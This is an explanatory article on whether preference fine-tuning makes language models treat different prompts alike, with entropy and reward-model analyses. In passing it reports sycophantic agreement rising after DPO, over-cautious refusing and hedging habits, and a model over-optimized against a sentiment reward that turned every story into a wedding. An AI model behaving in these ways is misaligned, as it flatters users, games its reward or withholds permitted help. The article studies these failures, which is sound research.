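# Does preference fine-tuning make language models less sensitive to the individual input?

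## What would it mean for a model to treat different inputs too much alike?

A language model generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. To make an assistant, developers first train a model to predict a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then train it further on examples and judgements of good answers, which is called post-training. One part of post-training is preference fine-tuning, in which people, or a model standing in for them, compare two answers and pick the better one, and training moves the model toward the kind they pick. The worry is that a general preference for, say, full or cautious answers might spread to every request, including requests that such answers don't suit.

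Suppose one person asks for the capital of France and another asks how a vaccine works. The first answer takes one line and requires only recall. The second takes several paragraphs and requires choosing what to leave out and making sure the steps follow from each other. It may also need a qualification or two, since protection varies between vaccines and between people, whereas the first needs none. There is no reason to refuse either request.

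The companies that build assistants ask for this kind of difference. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) approves of a one-line answer to a question about the capital of France and rejects a paragraph that opens with the country's history, cuisine and art. For complicated topics, it wants longer and more detailed answers. The right level of confidence can also change when a single word in the question changes, as in OpenAI's example of asking for the MD5 hash of "hello" or "gremlin". An MD5 hash is a string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. A model should give the hash of "hello" plainly, because that hash appears all over the web and the model can recall it. The hash of "gremlin" is not widely available online, so the answer should express uncertainty and point to a tool.

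A model can also treat inputs too much alike when deciding what to refuse. A question about how an anthrax vaccine protects people and a request for steps to mail someone anthrax both mention anthrax, but the model should answer the first and refuse the second. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's equivalent document, rejects help of a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" kind. It also warns that a model taught to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, may pick up a broader habit of covering itself. Both documents state what the companies intend, and whether training achieves it has to be tested.

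### From base model to assistant

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers, followed by preference fine-tuning. SFT is usually called instruction tuning when the examples answer instructions. Lambert (2025) treats this order as the standard recipe in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The best-known form of preference fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break it into three steps. Developers collect human judgements of the model's outputs. They fit a reward model, a second model that gives an answer to a prompt a score meant to predict those judgements. Then they train the language model to produce answers that score well. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues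 (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, write the quantity that this last step maximizes as

R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β · KL(π_RL(y | x) ‖ π_SFT(y | x))

where x is the prompt, y the answer and RM the reward model's score. The KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model, and β sets the price of moving (0.05 in their experiments). This price is the KL penalty. Note that the reward model scores an answer together with its prompt. Nothing in the formula asks for uniformity as such, and a good reward model would rate one line highly for the capital and poorly for the vaccine.

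Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal, but it trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

A further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces preferences with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the usual reason for choosing RLVR over RLHF, which is that it avoids a reward model and its noise. This was possible because every prompt in Mellum2's reinforcement learning data had an unambiguous correctness check.

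Olmo 3 is the most useful case for research on what each training stage does, because its developers published the data and intermediate models for the whole process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three variants of one base model. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. Both were trained with SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. RL-Zero was trained with RLVR directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

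Other developers combine the training stages differently. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, reports that work on verifiable reasoning and agents often skips preference fine-tuning. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, kept a reward-model stage for open-ended answers that no program can check. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* says that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was pretrained on large datasets and then underwent "substantial post-training".

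A difference between a base model and a finished assistant could come from any training stage in between. To attribute it to preference fine-tuning, researchers have to compare the model just before that stage with the same model just after it.

### Three kinds of sameness

Suppose someone asks a model the capital question and the vaccine question many times, before and after a stage of training, and finds the later answers more alike. Three quite different changes could explain this.

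A model's repeated answers to a single prompt may have become more alike. Before fine-tuning, some accounts of the vaccine opened with the immune system, some with the history of smallpox and some with an analogy; afterwards, they all opened with the immune system. This is within-input narrowing, a loss of within-input diversity. A more familiar term, mode collapse, means that a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers or styles, whether within one prompt or across many.

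Another possibility is a uniform shift, in which every answer changes in the same way. Each one might gain a friendly opening and a closing offer of help, forty words in all. The capital answer would then be too long, but the vaccine answer would still be longer by the same number of words as before.

Alternatively, the gap in length may have closed, so that the question about the capital and the question about vaccines each get a paragraph. The length of the model's answer no longer depends on what the question needs. Flattening is this loss of input sensitivity. It can happen without narrowing, because a hundred answers about vaccines can differ in every sentence and still all be one paragraph long.

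Standard measures of diversity do not separate these cleanly. Kirk and colleagues drew sixteen answers to each of 500 prompts and computed two kinds of diversity. Per-input diversity compares the sixteen answers to one prompt with each other, then averages over prompts. Across-input diversity pools one answer from every prompt and scores the variety of the pool. RLHF lowered per-input diversity substantially. It lowered across-input diversity less, and only on some measures. A little information theory shows why a fall in across-input diversity isn't enough to establish flattening.

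### Splitting variety into two parts

Entropy, written H, measures in bits how unpredictable something is. An outcome that never varies has an entropy of zero, and a fair coin has one bit. Let X be the prompt and Y some feature of the answer, such as its length or whether it contains a hedge. Then

H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the total variety of answers over all prompts together. H(Y | X), the within-input diversity, is the variety that remains once the prompt is known. The mutual information, I(X;Y), is the part of the variety that the prompt accounts for. It measures how much you can tell from an answer alone about which prompt produced it.

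Across-input diversity, as Kirk and colleagues define it, corresponds loosely to H(Y), the total, because their scores compare texts rather than measure entropy. The total can fall because answers depend less on their prompts, or merely because each prompt now gets a narrower range of answers. Only the first, a fall in I(X;Y), would point to flattening.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, use the identity to sort the reasoning of AI agents under reinforcement learning into four regimes. When both I and H(Y | X) are high, the text varies within each input and still depends on which input it is. They call this diverse reasoning and consider it desirable. High I with low H(Y | X) is compressed reasoning, where the model does nearly the same thing each time it sees an input but does different things for different inputs. Low I with high H(Y | X) is template collapse, where the wording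 varies a lot but the variation isn't tied to the input. When both are low, the output is the same everywhere. Template collapse is easy to miss if one monitors only the variety of repeated samples, because that variety stays high.

Suppose half of all prompts are like the capital question and half are like the vaccine question, and every answer is either short or long.

| Long answers to capital-type prompts | Long answers to vaccine-type prompts | Total variety H(Y), bits | Variety within a prompt type, bits | Dependence I(X;Y), bits |
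|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 60% | 99.2% | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.21 |

In the top row, answers to each prompt type have the fitting length 90% of the time. Half of all answers are long, so the total entropy of answer length is one bit. Within each type the split is 90 to 10, which has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The prompt type explains the remaining 0.53 bits.

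If training pushes both types of prompt to 95% long answers, dependence drops to zero. The answers still vary in length, but that variation is unrelated to the question. If training instead makes the model answer every prompt at its fitting length every time, variety within a type vanishes, and the model counts as collapsed under the usual test of repeated sampling, even though dependence has nearly doubled, to a full bit. Mode collapse within a prompt can therefore accompany greater input sensitivity, and evidence that a model repeats itself is not by itself evidence that it treats different questions alike.

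Mutual information measures only how much the answer depends on the input. A model that always gave essays on Paris and one-liners on vaccines would also score one bit, even though those lengths don't suit the questions. The measure also doesn't account for whether the feature driving the answer ought to matter. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which the model goes along with the user's stated view, more than doubled after DPO and stayed up through RLVR. Preference fine-tuning made the model respond more to something in the input, but this was clearly not an improvement.

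### The slope and the intercept

A more practical test brings in what the prompt needs. Have people rate each prompt for need, say from 0 to 10 for how much explanation it calls for, without showing them the model's answers. (Raters who have seen a long answer may decide that the question deserved one.) Then fit a straight line to the model's behaviour:

behaviour = a + b × (need − average need)

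The intercept a is the behaviour at average need, and the slope b is how much the behaviour changes for each extra point of need. When the line is fitted before and after the training stage in question, a higher intercept means a shift and a lower slope means flattening. Narrowing appears only as less variation among repeated answers to the same prompt, with no change in the intercept or slope.

Suppose a model initially writes 20 words for prompts at need 0 and 320 words for prompts at need 10, with an average need of 5. The slope is 30 words per point of need, and the intercept, measured at the average need, is 170 words. If training adds 100 words to every response, the lengths at the two ends become 120 and 420, so the intercept rises to 270 and the slope stays at 30. If training instead changes those lengths to 145 and 195, the slope falls to 5 and the intercept stays at 170. The intercept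 stays the same only because the average need is subtracted from each prompt's need. Without that step, the intercept would be the length at need 0, and its rise from 20 to 145 would look like a general increase in length.

The same line can be fitted for other behaviours by defining need as the chance of being wrong for hedging, the actual danger of the request for refusals, and the difficulty of the problem for effort. Noise in the ratings of need makes any slope look flatter than it is. But if the ratings are the same before and after training, the noise distorts both slopes about equally, so they can still be compared.

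The choice of scale is a harder problem. Adding 100 words to every answer leaves the difference between the two ends at 300 words but cuts the ratio between them from 16 to 3.5, so an analyst comparing ratios would report flattening, while one comparing word counts would report a shift. Yes-or-no behaviours have the same problem because their rates cannot exceed 100%. Between the first and last rows of the table above, training multiplied the odds of a long answer by 13.5 for both types of prompt, which is a uniform shift on the odds scale. But the rate of long answers to vaccine prompts had little room to rise, and dependence on the prompt fell from 0.53 bits to 0.21. A strong enough shift can therefore flatten behaviour in practice, and researchers should choose a scale before looking at the results.

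A model may also pass the test on one behaviour and fail it on another. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026), models explained the same thing at five levels of complexity. Their answers reliably got longer as the requested complexity rose, with DeepSeek-V3.1 lengthening its answer at every step for 98.98% of inputs. Jargon and information content did not rise reliably, and for some inputs both fell when they should have risen. The prompts stated the desired level, which is easier for a model than inferring it. The comparison does not involve a training stage, so it illustrates the method but does not show the cause.

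### Sameness worth having

A slope of zero is sometimes the right answer. If a person rewords the question about the capital, or misspells France, the reply should not change. But what counts as mere rewording depends on the behaviour in question. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who asks for a web form "with no markdown formatting". The right reply is the bare code, but without those words it would be the formatted version. In another of its examples, a user asks for instructions for mailing anthrax, in iambic pentameter, and the approved answer declines in verse. The request for verse should change the form of the reply but not the refusal.

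Narrowing can also be welcome when the lost variety consists of mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 base model was right on 56% of attempts, so much of the variety in its answers came from errors. The finished Think model was right on 93%. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, therefore measured how much of the loss in diversity remained when they compared only correct answers with one another. The share depended heavily on the task. It was 83.4% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, but 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, where the rest of the loss came from the model writing fewer incorrect programs.

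## Why might training on preferences make behaviour uniform?

The best outcome that preference fine-tuning could reach has an exact formula, which gives each prompt its own distribution of answers. The training objective therefore does not by itself make a model treat different prompts alike. If behaviour does become more uniform, the cause must be the rewards, how strongly training acts on them, or a failure to reach that best outcome.

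### The best outcome for each prompt

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, a paper on making reward models more robust, write the objective as an average over prompts. For a single prompt x, the objective is the average reward minus the KL penalty:

J(x) = Σ_y π(y | x) · r(x, y) − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

where π is the model in training, r is the reward, and π_ref is the reference model, usually the SFT model. The best possible π is

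π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Training multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/β). Dividing by Z(x) then makes the new probabilities add up to one. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) explains that Z(x) is a sum over the answers to one prompt, so each prompt has its own value of Z.

To see why this is the best π, solve the second formula for r and put the result into the first. After some cancelling,

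J(x) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π*(· | x))

Training cannot change the first term. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so J(x) is highest there. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*), so the argument covers both.

Z(x) cancels in the ratio between the probabilities of two answers to the same prompt, so training multiplies the odds of one answer against the other by exp(reward gap / β). Suppose a reference model gives long answers to 10% of prompts like the capital question and 90% of prompts like the vaccine question, the reward model scores the fitting length 0.2 higher in both cases, and β is 0.1. The odds of the fitting length rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. Long answers fall to 1.5% on capital-type prompts and rise to 98.5% on vaccine-type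 prompts, and the dependence of length on the prompt grows from 0.53 bits to 0.89. Preference fine-tuning therefore makes behaviour more sensitive to the input when the reward model favours answers that suit the prompt.

If the reward model instead gives long answers a bonus of 0.26 on every prompt, their odds shift uniformly, as in the earlier table, and dependence drops to 0.21 bits.

The argument assumes a model flexible enough to reach π* on every prompt at once. Real models use the same parameters for all prompts, so an update from a vaccine question also changes answers about capitals. A habit could spread this way from prompts where it is rewarded to prompts where it isn't, even under a perfect reward model.

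### Rewards that hardly depend on the prompt

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. The usual approach, the Bradley–Terry model, takes the probability that a rater picks y₁ over y₂ to be

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and training widens the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer. Since both answers are normally on topic, features of the answers alone are often enough to predict which one won. Liu and colleagues give the example of a data set in which the winning answer is the longer one 80% of the time. A reward model can then be right 80% of the time just by counting tokens, the pieces of text that language models process. They also prove that ordinary training cannot always establish whether a feature like length caused the raters' choices, because it may be perfectly correlated with real quality in the data. Length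 is a likely candidate. People usually prefer more detailed and comprehensive answers, and these have more words, as *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* points out.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested this by swapping prompts. They took pairs of answers from two data sets used to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and had the model score each pair again under prompts drawn at random from the same data. The gap in score between the chosen and the rejected answer stayed centred near its original value, so the model was scoring the answers largely without regard to the prompt.

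It's less clear how much this matters in practice. Two answers about vaccines are both useless replies to a question about Paris, and a model in training rarely produces such replies, so errors in judging them may do little harm. A better test would score short and long answers, all on topic, under prompts that need different lengths. The same reservation applies to *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), which found that deleting the question generally changed the scores of worked solutions less than other deletions did. A worked solution often reveals most of its question, but much less about how much explanation the person wanted.

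### What raters and data leave out

Some of the uniformity may come from the raters' judgements. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of only 63% to 77% among raters, or between raters and researchers. Standard methods fit one reward model to everyone's choices and treat the disagreement as noise, so the majority's preference prevails. The majority can still favour different things on different prompts, but pooling becomes a problem if most raters apply a fixed taste, such as one for thorough answers, whoever is asking. For example, a user may mention being a nurse who only needs the interval between two doses. If the raters reward a full explanation anyway, the reward model learns to ignore that detail. Raters are also often paid per comparison, which gives them a reason to hurry, and a hurried rater may look at the answers more closely than at the question.

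Limited data can have a similar effect. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes that limited preference data cannot separate the true reward from incorrect alternatives. A dataset might contain thousands of comparisons on questions that need explaining, where the longer answer usually deserves to win, and only a handful on questions such as naming a capital. "Longer is better" and "longer is better when the question needs explaining" would then predict nearly the same choices. More data of the same kind would not help much, and Casper and colleagues point out that many reward functions can fit even an infinite amount of feedback. Comparisons on which the two rules disagree would help.

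A reward model trained on few examples of one kind of prompt has to rely on what it learned from the others, even if it hasn't learned a wrong rule. Its estimate of the best response length for the rare kind therefore tends toward the average.

### Longer answers and flatter answers

A bonus for length and a drift toward the average length have quite different effects, which a simple reward makes visible. Let L be the length of an answer in words and L* the ideal length for its prompt, and suppose the reward is

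r(L) = −(L − L*)² / (2k) + cL

The first term falls as the answer departs from the ideal length, and a larger k means more tolerance. The second term adds a bonus of c for every word, on every prompt. The slope of this reward is −(L − L*)/k + c, and setting it to zero gives the best length:

L = L* + ck

If the ideal lengths are 10 words for the capital and 400 for the vaccine, and ck is 200, then the best lengths under this reward are 210 and 600. The difference is still 390 words, but the ratio falls from 40 to about 2.9.

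Without the bonus, if the reward model's target for each prompt moves three quarters of the way to the average ideal length of 205 words, the targets become about 156 and 254 words, and the difference between them shrinks to 97.5 words.

| Reward | Capital, words | Vaccine, words | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal lengths, no bonus | 10 | 400 | 390 | 40 |
| Bonus for length | 210 | 600 | 390 | 2.9 |
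| Target drifts toward the average | 156.25 | 253.75 | 97.5 | 1.6 |
| Both | 356.25 | 453.75 | 97.5 | 1.3 |

Only the drift causes flattening, because it cuts the slope to a quarter of its original value, while the bonus raises the intercept without changing the slope. Either could produce a measured length bias, so finding one doesn't establish flattening.

However, the bonus shifts both lengths equally only if k is the same for both prompts. Raters may mind padding less on an easy question, where they have already found the answer in the first line. If ck were 300 for the capital prompt and 100 for the vaccine prompt, the lengths would be 310 and 500, and the gap would shrink to 190 words. A bonus that ignores the prompt can therefore make lengths more uniform when tolerance for extra words varies with the prompt.

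These lengths maximize the reward alone, and the KL penalty pulls them back toward the reference model. If the reference model's lengths for a prompt follow a bell curve with mean m and variance s², the optimum is another bell curve, with mean

(1 − w) · m + w · (L* + ck), where w = s² / (s² + βk)

A small β puts nearly all the weight on the reward. If w were one half and the reference model's average lengths were already ideal, the drifting target would still leave a difference of about 244 words. So how much a poor reward model flattens behaviour depends on how far training moves the model from the reference model, which may have been more sensitive to the input.

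### How a small majority becomes a near certainty

Even a reward model that reproduces the raters' choices perfectly can lead to behaviour that differs from theirs. Slocum and colleagues work out the case of two possible answers, y and y′, where a share p of raters prefers y. A perfectly fitted Bradley–Terry model has a reward gap of log(p / (1 − p)). Putting this into the optimum gives

π(y) / π(y′) = [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)] · [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

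Training raises the odds among raters to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues report that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is usually between 10 and 100.

Suppose the two answers give the same explanation, but only one adds advice to see a doctor, and the reference model gives each answer half the time. If 60% of raters prefer the advice, the odds in its favour are 1.5, and with β at 0.1 the trained model's odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The trained model therefore includes the advice 98.3% of the time. On a prompt where 95% of raters prefer the advice, the model includes it practically always. The share of raters who prefer the advice differs by 35 percentage points between the two prompts, but how often the trained model includes it differs by less than two.

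On a prompt where only 40% prefer the advice, however, it appears 1.7% of the time. The 20-point gap in preference between this prompt and the 60% one has become a gap of almost 97 points in how often the advice appears. Amplification turns a graded preference into a nearly all-or-nothing response, which shrinks the differences between prompts on the same side of 50% and widens those between prompts on opposite sides.

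Whether amplification makes the model less sensitive to the prompt again depends on the scale. It multiplies every difference in log odds by ten, so the slope on that scale rises everywhere, including between the prompts at 60% and 95%. But a user experiences how often the advice appears, and by that measure the two prompts have become indistinguishable.

The result changes if the reference model already favours one option. If it included the advice only 1% of the time, a 60% preference would raise this to about 37%. A very slight preference also becomes a near certainty only when the penalty is weak. Slocum and colleagues expect an optimal model to settle on one of two synonyms even when people hardly care which it uses. But by their formula, a 51% preference becomes a 60% probability when β is 0.1, and β has to fall to 0.01 for it to reach 98%.

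Amplification can be useful too. In HH-RLHF, the preference data set on which Slocum and colleagues trained some of their models, raters disagreed 37% of the time. Much of this disagreement is thought to be random error, and if so, amplification filters out mistakes as a majority vote would. Always giving the best answer can also be right when the truth is uncertain, if one of the available answers expresses the right degree of confidence. Casper and colleagues note that a model 90% sure of a "yes" should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth time.

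The problem is worse when a narrow majority hides a large difference in value. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always score behaviour A as 1. They recognize behaviour B's value of 10 in 40% of cases but overlook it in the rest, scoring B as 0. B therefore averages 4, but A wins 60% of the comparisons. If the reference model is equally likely to choose either behaviour and β is 0.1, the trained model would choose A 98% of the time. A reward model that could pick out the cases where raters saw B's value could favour B there, but one that scores all cases together cannot.

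### Why training concentrates on one kind of answer

Amplification is a special case of a more general result. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that under common settings the optimum of the KL-regularized objective puts most of its probability on a single region of high-reward answers. Better optimization would therefore not prevent this concentration.

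One cause is that the formula for the trained model weights each answer by the exponential of its reward divided by β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value of β. At that value, if two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by only 0.1, the better one becomes 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A larger β gives the reference model more influence. In one of the group's simulations, a common kind of answer earned a reward of 0.75 and a rarer kind earned 1. The formula predicted that the model would switch from the common kind to the rarer one as β fell past about 0.13, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

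Equal rewards lead to concentration in a different way. RLVR often gives every correct answer a reward of 1. The exponential then multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so a correct answer that was rarer than another in the reference model stays rarer by the same ratio, whatever the value of β.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. All but one of the standard runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The theory explains only part of this, since the optimum with a KL penalty would keep both numbers in their original proportion. Any run that settled on 2 must have done so because of the course of training. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that without a KL penalty, putting all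 the probability on one of several equally good answers is also optimal.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to the direction of the KL divergence. The usual "reverse" KL tends to settle on one cluster of good answers, while "forward" KL penalizes a model for missing any of them. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition holds for models too simple to match their target, and that a flexible model can approach the same target under either divergence. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, since every answer the reference model can produce keeps some probability. The answers do keep some probability,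 but one in 10⁴³ is too small for an answer to appear in practice.

This dispute matters less for input sensitivity than it may seem. GX-Chen and colleagues state their theory for a single prompt and note that it applies to each prompt separately. The theory predicts a narrower range of responses to each prompt, which is compatible with full sensitivity to the input, as in the third row of the earlier table.

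### Would restoring diversity restore sensitivity?

Slocum and colleagues trace the loss of diversity to the KL penalty doing two jobs with one setting. It keeps answers plausible under the reference model, and it keeps them varied. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own weight:

J(x) = E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π(· | x)) − β · H(π(· | x), π_ref(· | x))

H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives answers that are unlikely under the reference model. When α equals β, this is the ordinary objective. Raising α above β takes the ordinary optimum to the power β/α, which makes the probabilities of whole answers more even. The results below are for two answers and a reference model that gives them equal probability.

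| Raters who prefer an answer | Ordinary training, β = 0.1 | Soft Preference Learning, α = 0.2 | Soft Preference Learning, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7% | 11.6% | 40% |
| 60% | 98.3% | 88.4% | 60% |
| 95% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 95% |

At α = 1 the model's behaviour matches the raters' preferences, and the 35-point difference between the second and third prompts returns. So the method can undo flattening caused by amplification. In practice, Slocum and colleagues got the best results at values between the ordinary setting and α = 1, because quality suffers when α is high.

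Soft Preference Learning cannot correct for a reward model that has the wrong target. Raising a bell curve to a power makes it wider or narrower without moving its centre. In the length example with the drifting target, answers to the same question would regain their diversity in length, but the averages would stay at 156 and 254 words, so the slope would still be a quarter of its ideal value.

The experiments mostly measured diversity among answers to the same input. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and compared 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. At a given quality, Soft Preference Learning produced more varied answers than DPO with a higher sampling temperature, the usual way to make outputs more random. With 128 attempts at each problem, it solved 10% more hard school mathematics problems than ordinary DPO, while DPO did best on the easy and medium ones.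 The method also improved calibration on two multiple-choice tests. Calibration is closer to input sensitivity because it relates confidence to accuracy across questions, but an overconfident model could improve by the same amount if its confidence were lower on every question.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as an anchor the good answer z that the reference model finds most likely. Every other good answer y gets the reward

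R(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

which exactly compensates for being rarer. If the reference model gives two correct answers 90% and 10% of the time and β is 0.1, the rarer one earns an extra 0.22, and both become equally likely at the optimum. In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both about equally often. On creative questions, one version raised the number of distinct kinds of answer to 4.62, from 4.01 before training, whereas two standard algorithms lowered it slightly. Variety of meaning, as measured by comparing numerical representations of the texts, still fell, by about as much as under standard training.

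MARA could also make a model less sensitive to its input. Suppose the reward model scores both a short and a long answer above the threshold, for both the capital and the vaccine prompts. MARA's training target is then half short and half long answers to each prompt. This removes any dependence on the prompt that the reference model had, such as the 0.53 bits in the earlier example. If only the length that suits each prompt passes the threshold, the dependence rises to nearly one bit. The outcome depends on whether the reward model scores length differently for different prompts. The same is true of the method of Lanchantin and colleagues, which trains on the most unusual of the high-scoring answers to a prompt.

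Work on the reward model is more directly relevant to flattening. Liu and colleagues added training examples that pair a prompt with answers written for other prompts. An answer written for the prompt is labelled better than one written for another prompt, and two answers written for other prompts are labelled a tie. A reward model that always favours length gets those ties wrong. Adding these examples raised the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 80.61% to 84.15%. On a benchmark that adjusts for length, a model trained with DPO on its judgements won 52.49% of comparisons, compared with 33.46% for a model trained using the ordinary reward model.

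In the length formula, the ties counter the bonus c. They do little to correct a target that has drifted toward the average, because an off-topic answer gives no information about how long an on-topic one should be. Mao and colleagues come closer to addressing that drift. For each pair of answers, they estimate how much of the reward gap is independent of the prompt, and train first on the pairs where this part is small. In those pairs, which answer is better depends on the prompt. But reordering can't add comparisons that are missing from the data, so raters would still need to have judged short and long answers to both kinds of question.

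## Do answers to different prompts become more alike, and at which training stage?

In theory, preference fine-tuning narrows the range of answers to each prompt. Whether answers to different prompts also become more alike is a separate question. The first reports that they do came from people who had simply spent a long time using the models.

### An early observation and its correction

In November 2022 a researcher writing as janus posted *Mysteries of mode collapse* on the forum LessWrong. The post compares two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which had been trained to follow instructions. When janus asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time, saying that there is no one answer to this question. It often put more than 99% of its probability on a single next token.

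So far this is within-input narrowing. But "Are AIs real?" got almost the same reply, which looks like flattening because the two questions need different answers. A model should say that bugs are real, while for AIs it might be fair to ask what the person means by "real".

Other observations in the post suggest the opposite. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while davinci chose fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Small changes to the wording usually didn't change the favourite number, but an entirely different prompt often did. When the prompt mentioned a fair die, the model favoured the highest number. Its answers to the same prompt varied little, but they still depended on the prompt, though not in any useful way.

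The most extreme case comes from a second-hand account. Paul Christiano told janus about a GPT model that OpenAI had accidentally trained too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the continuation ended up describing a wedding party, though the testers used only prompts from a fiction data set. This fits the earlier argument about reward models whose scores don't depend on the prompt, since a reward for positive sentiment is the same whatever the prompt asks for.

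janus originally attributed all of this to RLHF in the post, but learned from several sources later that month that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. The company had fine-tuned it on samples that human raters scored highly, which is a form of SFT, although the examples were selected by human preference.

In March 2023 other researchers tried some of the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The preference for 97 did not reappear. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model's choices were not consistently more varied than those of the two fine-tuned models. Another of the post's examples, a story whose narrator kept walking out, was also common in the base model, davinci, where someone left in six of the first ten continuations. The researchers suggested that the KL penalty in RLHF keeps the variety of a model's outputs close to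 that of its starting point, whereas ordinary SFT has no such penalty.

They measured the entropy of the next token, which could miss the relevant kind of similarity, because stories can differ in every sentence and still all end at a wedding. One critic also reported that text-davinci-003 kept writing rhymed verse after being told not to, while text-davinci-002 switched forms easily. Ignoring such an instruction is a loss of input sensitivity, but this was one person's experience. Nobody outside OpenAI could determine which training stage was responsible, because the company kept most of its training methods secret.

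### The first controlled test

Kirk and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing models whose training they knew. For their main experiment, they fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries to produce the SFT model. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons between summaries and used it for RLHF. Comparing the SFT model with the RLHF model isolates the effect of the preference stage, which comparing davinci with text-davinci-002 could not do.

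Three scores measure the variety of the summaries. The first counts distinct short sequences of words, with a correction for length. The second uses Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measures how far apart these lists are. The third uses another model to judge whether sentences from different summaries contradict or imply one another.

The first two scores showed the fall in diversity described earlier, large among summaries of the same post and small across posts, but the third did not. Kirk and colleagues took the small fall across posts as evidence that RLHF biases a model toward a particular style whatever the input, and called it the first rigorous demonstration of this effect.

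The evidence that answers to different inputs become more alike comes only from summarization. In initial experiments on instruction following, the researchers saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect that their diversity scores work poorly on long answers, and RLHF models also tend to write longer answers, which distorts the comparison. So the null result doesn't show that instruction following is unaffected.

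Best-of-16 sampling uses the same reward model as RLHF but doesn't train the SFT model further. It draws sixteen summaries of each post from the SFT model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. On the first two variety scores, the summaries it kept varied across posts about as much as the SFT model's, or more. Selecting summaries that the reward model scores highly therefore doesn't by itself explain the fall in variety.

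Best-of-16 is a gentler way of applying that taste, since it can make any given summary at most sixteen times as likely as before, and RLHF has no such limit. It was hardly less effective, though. GPT-4, which stood in for human judges, rated the best-of-16 summaries above the RLHF ones, so on this task the lost variety was not the price of better summaries. (On instruction following, RLHF came out ahead.)

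Raising the KL penalty, so that RLHF changed the model less, did not have the same effect. Diversity within each input fell further, and quality fell too.

### What a fall across prompts can hide

Across-input diversity can fall merely because the answers to each prompt vary less, as the entropy identity showed. This explanation can be tested for the Sentence-BERT score.

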